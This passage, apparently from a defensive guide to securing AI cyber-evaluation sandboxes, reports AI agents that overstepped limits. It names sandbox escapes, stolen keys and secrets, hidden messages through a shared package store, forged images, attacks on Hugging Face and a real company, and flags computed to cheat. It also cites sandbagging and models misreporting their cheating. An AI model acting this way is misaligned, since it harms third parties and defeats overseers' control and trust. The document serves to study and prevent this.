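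SC-7 also has a weakness that matters more for model tests than for ordinary systems. An assessor usually reviews the permitted connections one at a time, checking that each has an owner and a good reason. OpenAI's package store could have passed such a review, since it had an obvious purpose and existed partly to keep sandboxes from contacting public sites directly. The weakness came from combining two connections that were each reasonable. AC-4, which controls how information flows within and between connected systems, fits this problem better, and an assessor could use it to justify tracing whole paths.

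Zero-trust architecture, which NIST set out in SP 800-207 in 2020, assumes that an attacker may already be inside, so it does not trust a user or program just for being on the internal network. Each request to a resource goes through a checkpoint, which allows it only if a separate component approves that user, device and request. This suits a model test well, because the attacker really is inside. It would make it harder for an agent to move from the package store to other internal systems. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by requiring its internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate.

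Zero trust helps less with controlling the route to the internet. It mainly checks who is requesting a resource and whether they may use it. An agent requesting a package from the package store passes both checks, and the harm comes from what the store then does on the agent's behalf. Companies also often adopt zero trust so that staff can work from anywhere without relying on a guarded perimeter. The attackers in a test environment are not remote staff, and the environment still needs a perimeter.

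Penetration testers practise on deliberately vulnerable machines kept on a separate network, often a virtual one inside the tester's own computer. This prevents outsiders from taking over the machines and stops stray attack traffic from reaching other people's systems. Model evaluators can use the same setup unchanged for their targets.

The difference is where the attacker sits. A human tester's computer normally connects to the laboratory and to the internet at the same time:

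```
laboratory ← tester's computer → internet
```

The tester can look up a vulnerability, download a tool and use it in the laboratory, and no technical control prevents them from using it on a stranger's system. The safeguards are the tester's judgement, their contract and the criminal law. In a model evaluation, the sandbox takes the place of the tester's computer, so evaluators have to put the sandbox and its reference library inside the isolated network.

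A team member can give an offline agent some of what a human tester gets from the internet. When the agent asks for a tool or document, the team member can review the request, fetch the item and check it before adding it to the offline copy. This is slow, and the agent may try to mislead that person. It is workable for a few dozen runs of a difficult test, but not for the thousands that Irregular has to finish in two or three days.

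## Credentials, tool permissions and test materials

OpenAI's agents could leave each other messages in the package store because many workloads in the research environment used the same login to fetch packages. According to OpenAI, the login also let the agents write to the store, so they did not need to exploit a flaw. Network rules would not have prevented this because the messages stayed inside OpenAI. Testers therefore also have to control which secrets a model can reach, which actions its tools will carry out, and whether one run can affect another.

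### Keeping keys outside the sandbox

A credential is anything a system accepts as proof of identity, such as a password or an API key. Code in a sandbox can read whatever the sandbox holds, so testers should assume a model will find any real key they leave there. The easiest key to remove is the one for the model's own API, which only the harness needs. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to keep API keys out of the test environment.

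Some tests do need a service that requires a key. A broker, which is a program that runs outside the sandbox, can then add the key on the model's behalf:

1. Code in the sandbox sends a request without the key, together with a token that identifies the run.
2. The broker checks that the run is still in progress and may make this kind of request to this service.
3. It takes the key from a vault (an encrypted store for secrets), adds it and sends the request on.
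4. It removes any copy of the key from the reply, because some services repeat parts of the request, and passes the rest back.

Anthropic uses a broker in a service that runs agents for customers. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that in an earlier version, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker only had to trick Claude into reading its own environment to get them. Issuing narrower credentials would have relied on Claude being able to do little with them, an assumption that gets weaker as models improve. OpenAI's toolkit for customers who build agents also keeps credentials away from model-written code, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution*.

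Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a broker that their own company sells. They ran code in a sandbox, searched the sandbox for the key, and sent requests to websites that would have revealed any credential they received. All 16 security checks gave the expected result. The code could use a GitHub account without holding its key, and the broker did not send the key to any of the other sites they tried. The successful GitHub login matters because a sandbox with no network connection would also have leaked nothing. Sixteen checks are too few to estimate how often a broker fails, and the team did not test requests that a site redirects elsewhere.

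A broker stops a model from taking a key, but the model can still misuse the key's permissions. Kenney and colleagues scored the danger of a key with too many permissions at 20 out of 25 without a broker and 15 with one. The broker design for healthcare agents in *Caging the Agents* (2026) reduces this risk by limiting how often an agent can call a service, which services it can reach and how much data it can send.

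A vault also stores many keys in one place. On 19 July, agents with stolen cloud credentials read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secrets-management service, including credentials for the company's security monitoring sensors. The vault behind a test broker should therefore hold only the keys for that test and be in a separate account from the company's main vault.

Cyber tests often contain passwords on purpose, as clues. Testers should invent these and make sure they work only on the simulated target.

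### One credential for each run

On 26 June, agents used OpenAI's shared login and a flaw in the store to gain administrator rights. OpenAI removed the login from new workloads on 5 and 6 July. But the rebuilt store still accepted some requests from users who had not logged in, and OpenAI says an agent used such requests to rebuild the message board. On 9 July, agents also obtained anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year.

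In effect, anonymous access had replaced the shared login. On 20 July OpenAI blocked its research sandboxes from using the store, and later removed the store from that environment. In August it reported removing potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environments and reducing standing privileges, meaning access that an account keeps permanently.

A separate credential for each run is a better replacement for a shared login. The harness requests the credential when the run starts. It covers only what that run needs and expires when the run ends. If an agent misuses it, staff can identify the run from the logs and revoke its credential without stopping the other tests.

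This works only if agents cannot reach the key that signs the credentials. On 13 July agents stole the package store's signing key and used it to make their own administrator credentials. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Revoking individual credentials is useless after a key theft, because the agents can make more until someone replaces the key. The service that issues credentials should therefore be separate from the services that accept them.

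Two controls in SP 800-53 apply here. One of them, AC-6 (least privilege), requires an organisation to give users, and programs acting for them, only the access their tasks need. The package store shows the limits of this control. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents could create the main message board using only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. A reviewer who looked at one agent at a time could have approved those permissions, because the danger came from more than a thousand agents having them on the same store.

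IA-5, authenticator management, fits better. It requires organisations to protect credentials, replace compromised ones, and change a group account's credentials when its membership changes. If each run counts as a member, a shared login has to change whenever a run starts or ends, so in practice each run needs its own login. An optional addition to IA-5 bans storing unencrypted, permanent credentials inside applications, but none of NIST's baselines include it.

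### Checking each tool call

Each tool call names a tool and gives some details, such as an address or a file name, so the harness can compare it with a policy before carrying it out. For an exploit test without internet access, the policy might look like this:

| Tool | Allowed | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Run a command | Any command in this run's sandbox | Commands anywhere else |
| Read a document | Pages in the offline library | Any other address |
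| Reset the target | This run's own target | Every other machine |
| Submit an answer | The first five attempts | Further attempts |

The harness should block calls to any tool the policy does not list, and block all calls if the software that checks them against the policy stops working.

Separate software has to enforce these rules, because writing them in the prompt is not a substitute. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that training a model to follow rules reduces how often it attempts forbidden actions, but cannot guarantee that it never will. The model also must not be able to change the software that enforces the rules. The four agent programs that Pirch and colleagues examined did not meet this requirement for file access. In *Agenra* (2026), an agent may request calls but may not change the policy or approve its own requests.

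*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents and measures one design of this kind, the Open Agent Passport. Each agent has a signed document that lists what it may do and within what limits. The agent framework pauses every tool call while a program compares it with that document. The program decides without using a language model, so the same call always gets the same answer. It also signs a record of each decision.

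The check took a median of 53 milliseconds per decision over 1,000 requests, excluding the time requests took to reach the server. At that speed, 10,000 calls would add about nine minutes to a run, which is little for a test that lasts many hours.

Uchibeke also ran a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. With a permissive policy, 74.6% of 788 attempts succeeded, compared with none of 879 under the strictest policy, and nobody won the $5,000 prize.

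This comparison is less informative than it looks. Uchibeke says in one passage that the strictest policy grants no capabilities and sets a limit of zero dollars, but in another that it allows transfers to approved recipients. If the first description is right, a transfer could succeed only if someone bypassed the software. The contest would then be good evidence that persuading a model does not get past the check, but it would not test whether a policy can allow useful work while stopping harmful actions. Contestants also chose which level to attack, the only setting was banking, and Uchibeke founded the company that develops the system.

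The design checks each call separately, so an agent could reach a forbidden result through several permitted calls, for instance by splitting one large transfer into many small ones. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a system whose decisions also depend on earlier events, including which message led to an action and which approvals the action has.

The shell is the hardest tool for any such policy to control. If a model writes a program and then asks to run it, the request gives almost no indication of what the program will do. *Kairos* (2026) tracks where the data in a request came from, but acknowledges that an agent can disguise data to hide its origin, and that only confinement works against an agent that does. A model in a cyber test may well do this. Call checks are therefore most useful for tools that act outside the sandbox, such as the library and the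 submission tool in the table.

A second model can review tool calls that fixed rules cannot classify. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that the reviewing model it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each Hugging Face run it tested. Anthropic's new classifier blocks apparent escape attempts before the harness carries out the call. Both can make mistakes, so they should supplement fixed rules rather than replace them.

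### Protecting the test materials

Test materials include container images (the packaged files used to start containers), software packages, datasets and answer keys. If an agent can alter them or look up the answers, its score is not a valid measure of its ability.

Beginning on 9 July, an agent got OpenAI's package store to save the agent's own image under the name of a trusted image from CyberGym, a benchmark related to ExploitGym. The agent was trying to make its target start from the fake image, which would have given it control of the target and solved the task. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload had downloaded the fake.

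Whoever controls the image store can attach an image's name to a different image. A program calculates a digest from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the contents produces a different digest. If the harness requests each image by its digest and rejects anything that does not match, a fake image with the right name fails the check. Testers should keep the list of digests outside the store, since an agent that controlled both could change them together.

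Packages and datasets need the same treatment, partly because if a package changes between two tests, a difference in scores may come from the package rather than the models. An update can also break a task, and agents given impossible tasks were the most likely to start probing OpenAI's systems.

Answer keys need to be unpredictable as well as hidden. ExploitGym calculates its flags with a formula, and its public code includes a default value for the secret part, which let OpenAI's agents calculate the flags themselves. Wijk and colleagues report that one agent confirmed the method by extracting a real flag from its target and comparing it with a calculated one. The harness can prevent this by creating a random flag for each run, placing it in the target and giving the scorer the only other copy. A flag from one run will then not work in another.

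Other answers are harder to hide because the task depends on them. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library. It could send inputs to the hidden original and see the outputs, but not the code. The agent found a flaw that let it write files where the original was stored, copied the original into its submission and received a high reward. The connection between a model and a reference solution should therefore accept only test inputs.

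NIST's Secure Software Development Framework covers much of this. It recommends that software producers protect their code, give users a way to verify each release, and check the components they reuse. A 2024 supplement for AI models, SP 800-218A, adds the protection of training and testing data. Testers can adopt these practices almost unchanged, except that the framework expects producers to fix vulnerabilities, while the target in a cyber test has to keep them. If an automatic update patches the target, the task may become unsolvable without anyone noticing.

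SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an Open Source Security Foundation scheme, grades how reliably a producer can show where software came from. At build level 1, the producer supplies a record of how the software was made. At level 2, a hosted build service signs that record. At level 3, the service must also prevent builds from influencing each other, including through false entries in a shared cache, and keep the signing key away from the code being built.

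OpenAI's agents planted a false entry in the package store's cache and stole its signing key. SLSA's third level did not cover the store because it applies to systems that build software, but both of that level's rules would suit a test environment. A SLSA record is only evidence of origin, so testers still have to check for themselves that a task works.

### How penetration testers handle client secrets

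Penetration testers routinely come across clients' passwords and personal data. *The Penetration Testing Execution Standard* tells them to encrypt what they gather, mask sensitive details in the report, and destroy the data once the client has accepted the report. Scarfone and colleagues also advise teams to plan how they will store, send and destroy what they collect.

Evaluators should apply similar rules to transcripts, which can contain any password a model has found. Transcripts are easy to encrypt and mask, but destroying the data is harder. Kenney and colleagues point out that a key may spread from an agent's context into its history, logs, memory and generated code. If the developer later trains a model on those transcripts, the model may memorise the key, and deleting the transcripts will not remove it from the model. Evaluators also have a good reason to keep transcripts, since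 Anthropic found its incidents by searching old ones. They can replace real credentials in the transcripts with placeholders and tell the owners to change the exposed credentials.

Penetration tests and capability tests also differ on sharing passwords. When one member of a penetration testing team finds a password, the others are expected to use it, because the team is paid to find out how far a group of attackers could get. A capability test usually measures what one agent can do alone, so an agent that shares a password with others invalidates their results.

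### Separating runs from each other

If 50 agents run at the same time and each has a 1% chance of finding a way out of the sandbox, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, whether or not they can communicate. If they cannot, an escape usually involves only one agent. If they share storage, the first to escape can leave instructions for the other 49, which raises each agent's chance of getting out to as much as 39%. Escapes are then far more damaging, and the test scores are unreliable.

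The agents at OpenAI shared information quickly. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. Agents with identical tasks formed teams. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the group. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone.

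Removing permission to write files does not necessarily close such a channel. On the main board, agents put their messages in folder names. Even before they communicated deliberately, agents could see in the store's cache which packages others were fetching. If a store downloads and keeps whatever an agent asks for, every request changes what other agents can see. Making a shared store read-only is therefore not enough unless agents' requests also leave its visible contents unchanged.

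Targets should be separate too. On 19 July an agent took over the programs that answered connections to its target, and OpenAI says other agents were connecting to those programs.

SP 800-53's control for shared resources, SC-4, mainly concerns information that one user leaves behind by accident. Another control, SC-31, covers deliberate signalling through hidden channels, but NIST includes it in none of its baselines. Leaving it out is reasonable for an office network, where few users would try to signal this way, but not for a test in which hundreds of agents have the same goal.

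Separating test runs also does not undo what a model learned in training. Rebuilding the package store in July cleared the old messages, but agents started the new board two days later. OpenAI had trained their model while the earlier board existed. In one training run that contributed to the model, serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply as the run went on. Developers therefore need to separate runs as strictly during training as during testing.

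## Scope and authorisation

Scope defines which targets, actions and networks are permitted in a test, while isolation, network rules and credentials limit what an agent is technically able to do. Penetration testers depend on scope more than on any technical barrier. Developers can copy most of the paperwork that penetration testers use, but not a human tester's reasons for obeying it.

### How a penetration tester gets permission

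The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) places scoping before any testing. Its *Pre-engagement Interactions* section begins with a meeting about what to test, which should produce an explicit list of internet addresses. Clients sometimes want the tester to find the network unaided, as a real attacker would, but PTES puts avoiding legal risk ahead of realism.

The tester then checks that the client owns every target. Many companies rent their servers, email or firewalls, and a client cannot give permission on a supplier's behalf, so the tester has to ask the supplier as well. Otherwise the tester might break into a machine that belongs to someone else, such as a hospital. NIST's testing guide, SP 800-115 (Scarfone et al.), recommends the same check and suggests looking up the owner of each public IP address in the registration records.

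The scope defines what to test, and the rules of engagement define how to test it, including the testing hours, how to handle sensitive data and whom to call in an emergency. Under PTES, for example, testers can prove that they reached a database by recording its structure, without opening anyone's records. The emergency contact list includes the testers, their manager, two technical contacts at each target organisation and a senior manager at the client. Each person should give two ways to be reached at any hour.

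SP 800-115 includes a template for rules of engagement, with headings for staff, schedule, equipment, methods and data handling. It also has sections for the target systems, any systems the testers must leave alone, and what happens if something goes wrong, including the conditions for halting and restarting the test. The last page is for signatures. According to NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, the finished document gives the team authority to carry out the listed activities without asking for further permission. Any other activity needs a new request, which under PTES both sides have to sign.

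The client signs an authorisation letter, which PTES calls the Permission to Test. In it, the client confirms that it knows what the testers will do and that testing can crash systems, and agrees not to hold the testers liable for crashes. Testing must not start before the client has signed.

### Why the rules bind a human tester

A contract gives the tester a financial reason to stay in scope, since a firm that strays may lose its fee and owe damages. Testers also need to protect their reputation and certificates, because clients hire on them. The strongest reason is criminal law. Offences under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and the UK's Computer Misuse Act depend on whether access is authorised, so a command that is lawful against one address can be a crime against another. SANS, a security training organisation, offers a worksheet for writing rules of engagement, which it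 says is meant to keep testers out of prison. PTES also warns testers not to rely on their firm's lawyers, because the individual tester will be held responsible for breaking a local law.

None of these reasons applies to a model. The signed authorisation is also less useful. A developer that builds its own target can authorise an attack on it without asking anyone, but that permission covers nothing outside the test range. That leaves the written rules, which a model follows only as far as its training leads it to.

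### Scope written into the prompt

The prompt usually contains the only rules the model is given. In the 2026 incidents, it gave much less detail than a penetration tester would accept. Anthropic found that none of the prompts in its four incidents stated which systems were in scope or limited where the model could look for the flag. AISI had not told its agents to avoid attacking over the internet or deceiving people, because it had not thought models with alignment training needed such instructions. Its prompt also included the line "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work", according to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026).

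Anthropic now asks outside testers to name the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access".

The difference matters because a claim can be false, as it was in all four of Anthropic's incidents. A model that believes it is offline and then finds a working website can conclude either that the testers made a mistake or that the website is part of a simulation, and only the second conclusion lets it carry on. Anthropic's internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on this question and decided that it was inside a sealed copy of the internet. Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from Mythos 5's own incident, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79%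 of it to be a likely sign of real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such signs in about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic attributes this gap mainly to biased reasoning, but the false claim helped support that reasoning. An instruction not to go online stays valid even when someone has misconfigured the network. It also makes violations easy to recognise, because a model that then goes online has broken a rule.

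The other parts of a penetration tester's paperwork have rough equivalents too:

| Element | In a penetration test | In a model test |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Addresses that the client owns | Exact hosts and accounts, all built by the testers |
| Excluded systems | A named list, plus everything unlisted | Everything unlisted, including public websites and other runs' targets |
| Methods | Agreed in writing, including any deception of staff | Whether the agent may contact people, create accounts or publish files |
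| Stop conditions | Risk of damage, or unexpected live data | A missing target, or signs that a system is real |
| Emergency contact | A phone number that someone always answers | A command that ends the run and alerts staff |
| Permission | The system owner's signature | Approval by a named member of staff |

The stop command seems especially useful. Anthropic's research model had started looking elsewhere after its target shut down on a timer. Anthropic reran this part of the test and told the model it could end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason why the environment had failed. The model then gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. When Anthropic added the same instruction at a later point, where the model was already reasoning about whether the internet was real, the model gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

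The abort command also has to work. In the January incident, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target by giving the target an address that another machine was using. It tried to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented this. It tried to abort seven more times during the run. In the same run, it also broke into a third party's machine. A human tester who was unable to abort would have phoned someone.

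### When the fictional target shares a real name

Irregular missed a small real website when it checked its invented company name. Even a thorough check can go out of date, since anyone can register a matching web address the next day.

In one Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic analysed, the model spent about 1,800 actions on the intended target without finding the flag. It then looked for anything else belonging to the company and found a real company with a nearly identical name. It downloaded that company's user records and deleted an account. When Anthropic paused the transcript during the attack and questioned the model, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. Asked who had granted the authorisation, it said every time that nobody had. It raised the question without being asked in only 1.5% of reruns.

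The model had assumed the company was in scope because it shared the target's name and the exercise network could reach it. That assumption would have been harmless in a properly sealed test. Penetration testers also sometimes receive only a company's name, but they check who owns each system before attacking it.

Testers can avoid the problem by giving exact addresses instead of names. They can also use the endings that internet standards reserve for testing and examples, such as ".test", which nobody can register. These endings reveal that the company is fictional, so testers who want realism could register the matching addresses themselves.

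### Whether a prompt counts as a control

The best evidence that prompts help keep models in scope comes from OpenAI. After the Hugging Face incident, it built an evaluation that measures how readily a model compromises out-of-scope infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It compared the lightweight prompts it uses for research models with the harness and system prompt from Codex, its coding product. The Codex prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. In preliminary experiments, the Codex setup could cut the rate of such attacks to less than 1% of the baseline.

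That is a very large effect for a change that takes so little effort, but the figure is incomplete. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the wording's contribution is unknown. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI credits the ChatGPT harness with a similar drop of more than 100-fold, which makes it unclear which product OpenAI tested. Because the result is a ratio, the number of remaining attacks also depends on the original rate. If agents attacked outside systems in 10% of runs before the change, they would still do so in 0.1%, or about three runs in 3,000. A more cautious prompt might also lower the model's score on the test, but OpenAI's figure covers only the attacks.

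Anthropic tested the effect of wording alone by restarting Mythos 5 from points near its harmful actions and inserting a reminder that only the hosts, services and accounts named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% when one turn had passed, and 40% after three turns. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect.

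Opus 4.7 responded more to cues about permission than to evidence that the company was real. It acted against the real company in about 69% of reruns of the unchanged transcript, and proof that the company was a long-established business made almost no difference. The rate fell to about 23% when a notice on the company's system stated that access was not permitted, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading data. It fell to zero when the operator told the model directly that access was prohibited.

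These experiments began after the models had already started misbehaving, so stating a clear scope at the start of a run might work better than the results suggest. But by the end of a long run, a rule at the top of the prompt can be thousands of steps back. The harness can repeat the scope with every tool result, which adds little overhead.

Models also exceed clearly stated limits. AISI's agents knew which networks they were allowed to attack and still overstepped, and most of the OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face had recognised that it was out of scope. Anthropic has since simulated a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious code or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates are probably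 higher than an ordinary test would produce, because the AI running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models also seemed to think, correctly, that something about the situation was fake.

In similar simulations, models sometimes reinterpreted a rule instead of defying it. One argued that publishing a package to a public registry "isn't really 'attacking' the registry". A longer list of prohibitions could close that loophole, but a capable model will find others.

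How well a prompt works also depends on the model's training, so a good result with one model is weak evidence about another. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face scenario, Anthropic told the models that exploiting an unrelated vulnerability did not count as a solution. None of its released models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating attacked it in 38% of runs.

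The main objection to relying on prompts is that a control should hold when the model ignores it. After its own incident, AISI concluded that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". Security practice is more permissive about written rules. Under SP 800-53 control PL-4, rules of behaviour, users sign a statement of what they may do before they get access. But PL-4 relies on another control, PS-8, which requires a formal process for punishing people who break the rules, and developers have no equivalent for a model.

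A prompt is worth having because it can reduce the number of out-of-scope attempts, and it should be as specific as a penetration tester's scope. Developers should make the sandbox and network barriers as strong as they would need to be without the prompt.

### Who is responsible when an agent leaves scope

A penetration tester who attacks the wrong system is the obvious person to blame, but if an AI agent does it, blame could fall on the developer that trained the model, the company that ran the test or the staff who approved it. According to the law firm Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), no court had decided a criminal case about autonomous hacking by AI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as of the end of July 2026.

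The CFAA is difficult to apply here because it mostly punishes people who act knowingly or intentionally, and the staff who ran these tests intended an attack on a simulated target. Alston & Bird distinguishes three situations. Someone who tells an agent to hack a company is guilty in the ordinary way, because the agent is only a tool. If someone gives vague instructions to an agent with known hacking abilities, a court might ask whether the break-in was foreseeable, and deliberate ignorance would be no defence. If nobody could have anticipated the break-in, intent is hard to prove.

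Cyber tests do not fit neatly into any of these. Alston & Bird lists ignored warnings and disabled safety controls as evidence against an operator, and capability tests disable safeguards by design. OpenAI staff had also seen agents getting online in May. According to *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), by the UK law firm Mishcon de Reya, the next organisation may find it harder to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

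One part of the CFAA applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and "recklessly causes damage" as a result. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) argues that running a highly capable model with its safeguards off and a link to outside networks could count as reckless. But in the wording it quotes, recklessness is the standard for the damage, and the access must still be intentional. The argument works only if a court treats the agent's access as the developer's own.

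The two precedents they cite do not settle this. In 1991, a US appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread across university, government and military computers. In 2021, a court let a claim go forward against Porsche over a remote software update that caused unintended damage to a car. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) also asks why OpenAI faces no charges when the Morris worm, too, was an experiment that escaped the lab. One answer is that Morris released his program so that it would enter other people's computers and Porsche chose to send its update, so only the damage was unintended, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet. AISI's case is closer to the precedents because it opened the connection on purpose, but it did so to let agents download tools.

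President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, directing the Justice Department to prioritise CFAA cases that involve AI. The order does not change what prosecutors have to prove.

Victims probably have better prospects in civil court. The CFAA lets them sue for damages, but only if someone has violated it. In March 2026, a US federal court ordered the AI company Perplexity to stop its browser agent from entering password-protected parts of Amazon's site after Amazon had withdrawn permission. When Alston & Bird wrote about the case, the order was on hold during an appeal. The court applied existing law to the agent's access, but Perplexity had sent its agent to Amazon deliberately, so the case offers little guidance on accidental access.

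Negligence law fits accidents better because it depends on whether a company took reasonable care, and the victim does not have to prove intent. Sumsub (2026) quotes Ahmed Ghappour of New York Law School, who calls the models "the company's tool" and thinks the more interesting questions lie in negligence and product liability. A recent California law supports this approach in civil cases by generally preventing a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability solely because the system acted autonomously.

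UK law is similar. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the basic offence under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to gain unauthorised access. Section 3 covers people who recklessly impair a computer, but only if they know that their act is unauthorised. The firm sees a possible gap in the law over whether it should be a crime to recklessly or negligently release a system that can cause real harm online.

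A penetration tester's client waives claims for crashes when it signs the Permission to Test, but Hugging Face and the other victims signed nothing. A developer and an outside evaluator can agree on which of them pays, but their contract cannot remove a victim's right to sue either one. Proving who was at fault also requires better records than evaluators usually keep. A commentary in SC Media recommends keeping a dated record of the harness version, actual network policy, list of targets and safeguard settings for every run. The developer could then compare what ran with what it had authorised.

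Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards, including the risk assessment, the containment they relied on and who approved the decision. They think such a record can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. It can also help the other side, because it proves that the company knew about the risk.

A prompt that names the targets and forbids everything else is also evidence that the developer did not intend a break-in, while an open-ended prompt looks more like Alston & Bird's vague instructions. But a developer whose own experiments show that models often ignore such limits would struggle to convince a court that stating them in the prompt was enough.

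## Checking the environment before a test

In 2026, several organisations were wrong about their own test environments. Irregular's customers thought their tests were offline, and AISI did not realise that a mistake in some of its prompts made the task look impossible within the rules. A few minutes of checking would probably have exposed both problems. Finding the flaws in OpenAI's package store would have taken a longer search by an attacker about as capable as the agents that eventually found them.

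### Trying the closed routes from inside

The simplest check is to run a short program in the sandbox before the model starts and have it try the things the model should be unable to do. The program has to use the same image, user account and network as the model's code, because an engineer's laptop may have a different connection. Reading the settings is not enough, since they show only the intended configuration. OpenAI describes Irregular's tests as "intended to be isolated from the internet", and a single web request from inside the sandbox would have revealed that they were not.

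| What the program tries | Correct result | Mistake it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Open a public website by name and by numeric address | Every attempt fails | An open connection, or a rule that covers only some kinds of address |
| Look up a name in a domain the testers own | No lookup reaches the testers' server | A name service that forwards requests to the internet |
| Request a package nobody approved | The mirror refuses | A mirror with live access |
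| Connect to another run's target | The attempt fails | Runs that are not separate |
| Reach its own target and submit a dummy answer | Both succeed | A broken network or a faulty checking program |

Without the last row, testers could mistake a crashed network for a sealed one. For the name lookup, they have to watch their own server, because the sandbox may receive an error even when the request got out.

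Anthropic asks its outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation. An evaluation can include thousands of runs, each in a newly created sandbox, so it would be safer for the harness to repeat the check at the start of each run. If the check fails, the harness should not start the model.

The program should also list the information that code in the sandbox can read. The agent OpenClaw found AISI's name in network settings and security certificates inside a sandbox, although AISI had initially blocked all outside access except proxies to language models. A model that knows who is running it can more easily work out that it is being tested.

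These probes find open routes but not hidden flaws. At OpenAI in July, for example, a web request from inside the containers would have failed, as the company intended.

### Reviewing the configuration

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (2026) compares three ways of looking for mistakes in a copy of its research platform. Having a coding agent read the platform's source code was the easiest to set up. It produced the most reports rated "high" or "critical", but an experienced engineer found that many of the problems were less serious than reported or impossible to exploit. Some were trade-offs AISI had made deliberately. Sorting the reports took so much of senior engineers' time that this method became the most labour-intensive.

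In the other two methods, a model attacked the running system, either alone as an agent or with a security researcher approving each action. Both methods revealed a mistake in how AISI had isolated its users from each other, which let an ordinary user reach other people's data. Exploiting it took five steps, and AISI thinks a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for under £150, and the whole two-week project cost less than £1,000 in language model computing.

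Those costs leave out staff time, and AISI tried the methods on only one platform. But the result makes sense, because someone reviewing settings one at a time can easily miss a fault that depends on several of them together. A developer could use code review for a quick first look and rely more on attacking a copy of the environment.

AISI published these results on 7 July 2026, less than three weeks before agents in one of its cyber tests began attacking outsiders. The exercise would not have prevented the attacks, because AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection. Such checks compare an environment with what its operators intended, so someone still has to review whether the intended setup is a good one.

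Two organisations working on a test also need to agree on what they intend. Irregular plans a clearer process for documenting each test's setup and assumptions with its customers. It also wants to review its environments before each run, which could catch new websites that match a fictional company's name.

### Having the model attack its own sandbox

Anthropic asks its outside testers to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox before they test it. The model first studies the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, and the sandbox has no internet access. Ideally it sits inside a second sandbox, so that a model that escapes the first is still inside the second. Anthropic advises a long search, because the evaluation may give the model thousands of chances to find the same flaw.

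Using the model under test to check the environment is sensible because an older model or an ordinary vulnerability scanner may miss flaws that the new model can find. AISI found in its platform exercise that different models had different strengths, so adding other capable models is also sensible.

The instruction to stop and report is the weakest part of the procedure. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Testers therefore need evidence of an escape that does not depend on the model's account. They could hide a flag between the inner and outer sandboxes, as Marchand and colleagues did in their container tests, and keep logs in the outer one. A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. A failed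 attempt would look the same whether or not the model was sandbagging, which is another reason to use several models.

The trial takes place offline, so it cannot confirm that the real test will be offline. Testers have to repeat the network checks once the sandbox is in its final setting. They should also rebuild everything the model touched, in case it left something that later runs could use.

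### Confirming that every task can be solved

An agent that cannot complete a task as intended can give up or look for another way, and OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task. Agents were more likely to join the message board and the attack on Hugging Face if they had harder tasks or reasoned for longer. Tasks that no model had ever solved dominated the discussion on the board. ExploitGym's creators have said that some of its tasks may be impossible.

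Impossible tasks can also teach bad habits during training. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to publish a post on a local social media site with a particular last-updated time, but the site had no setting for the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had full control of the machine, and used that control to change the time. Training rewarded tricks like this. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs for the model that later led the attack on Hugging Face.

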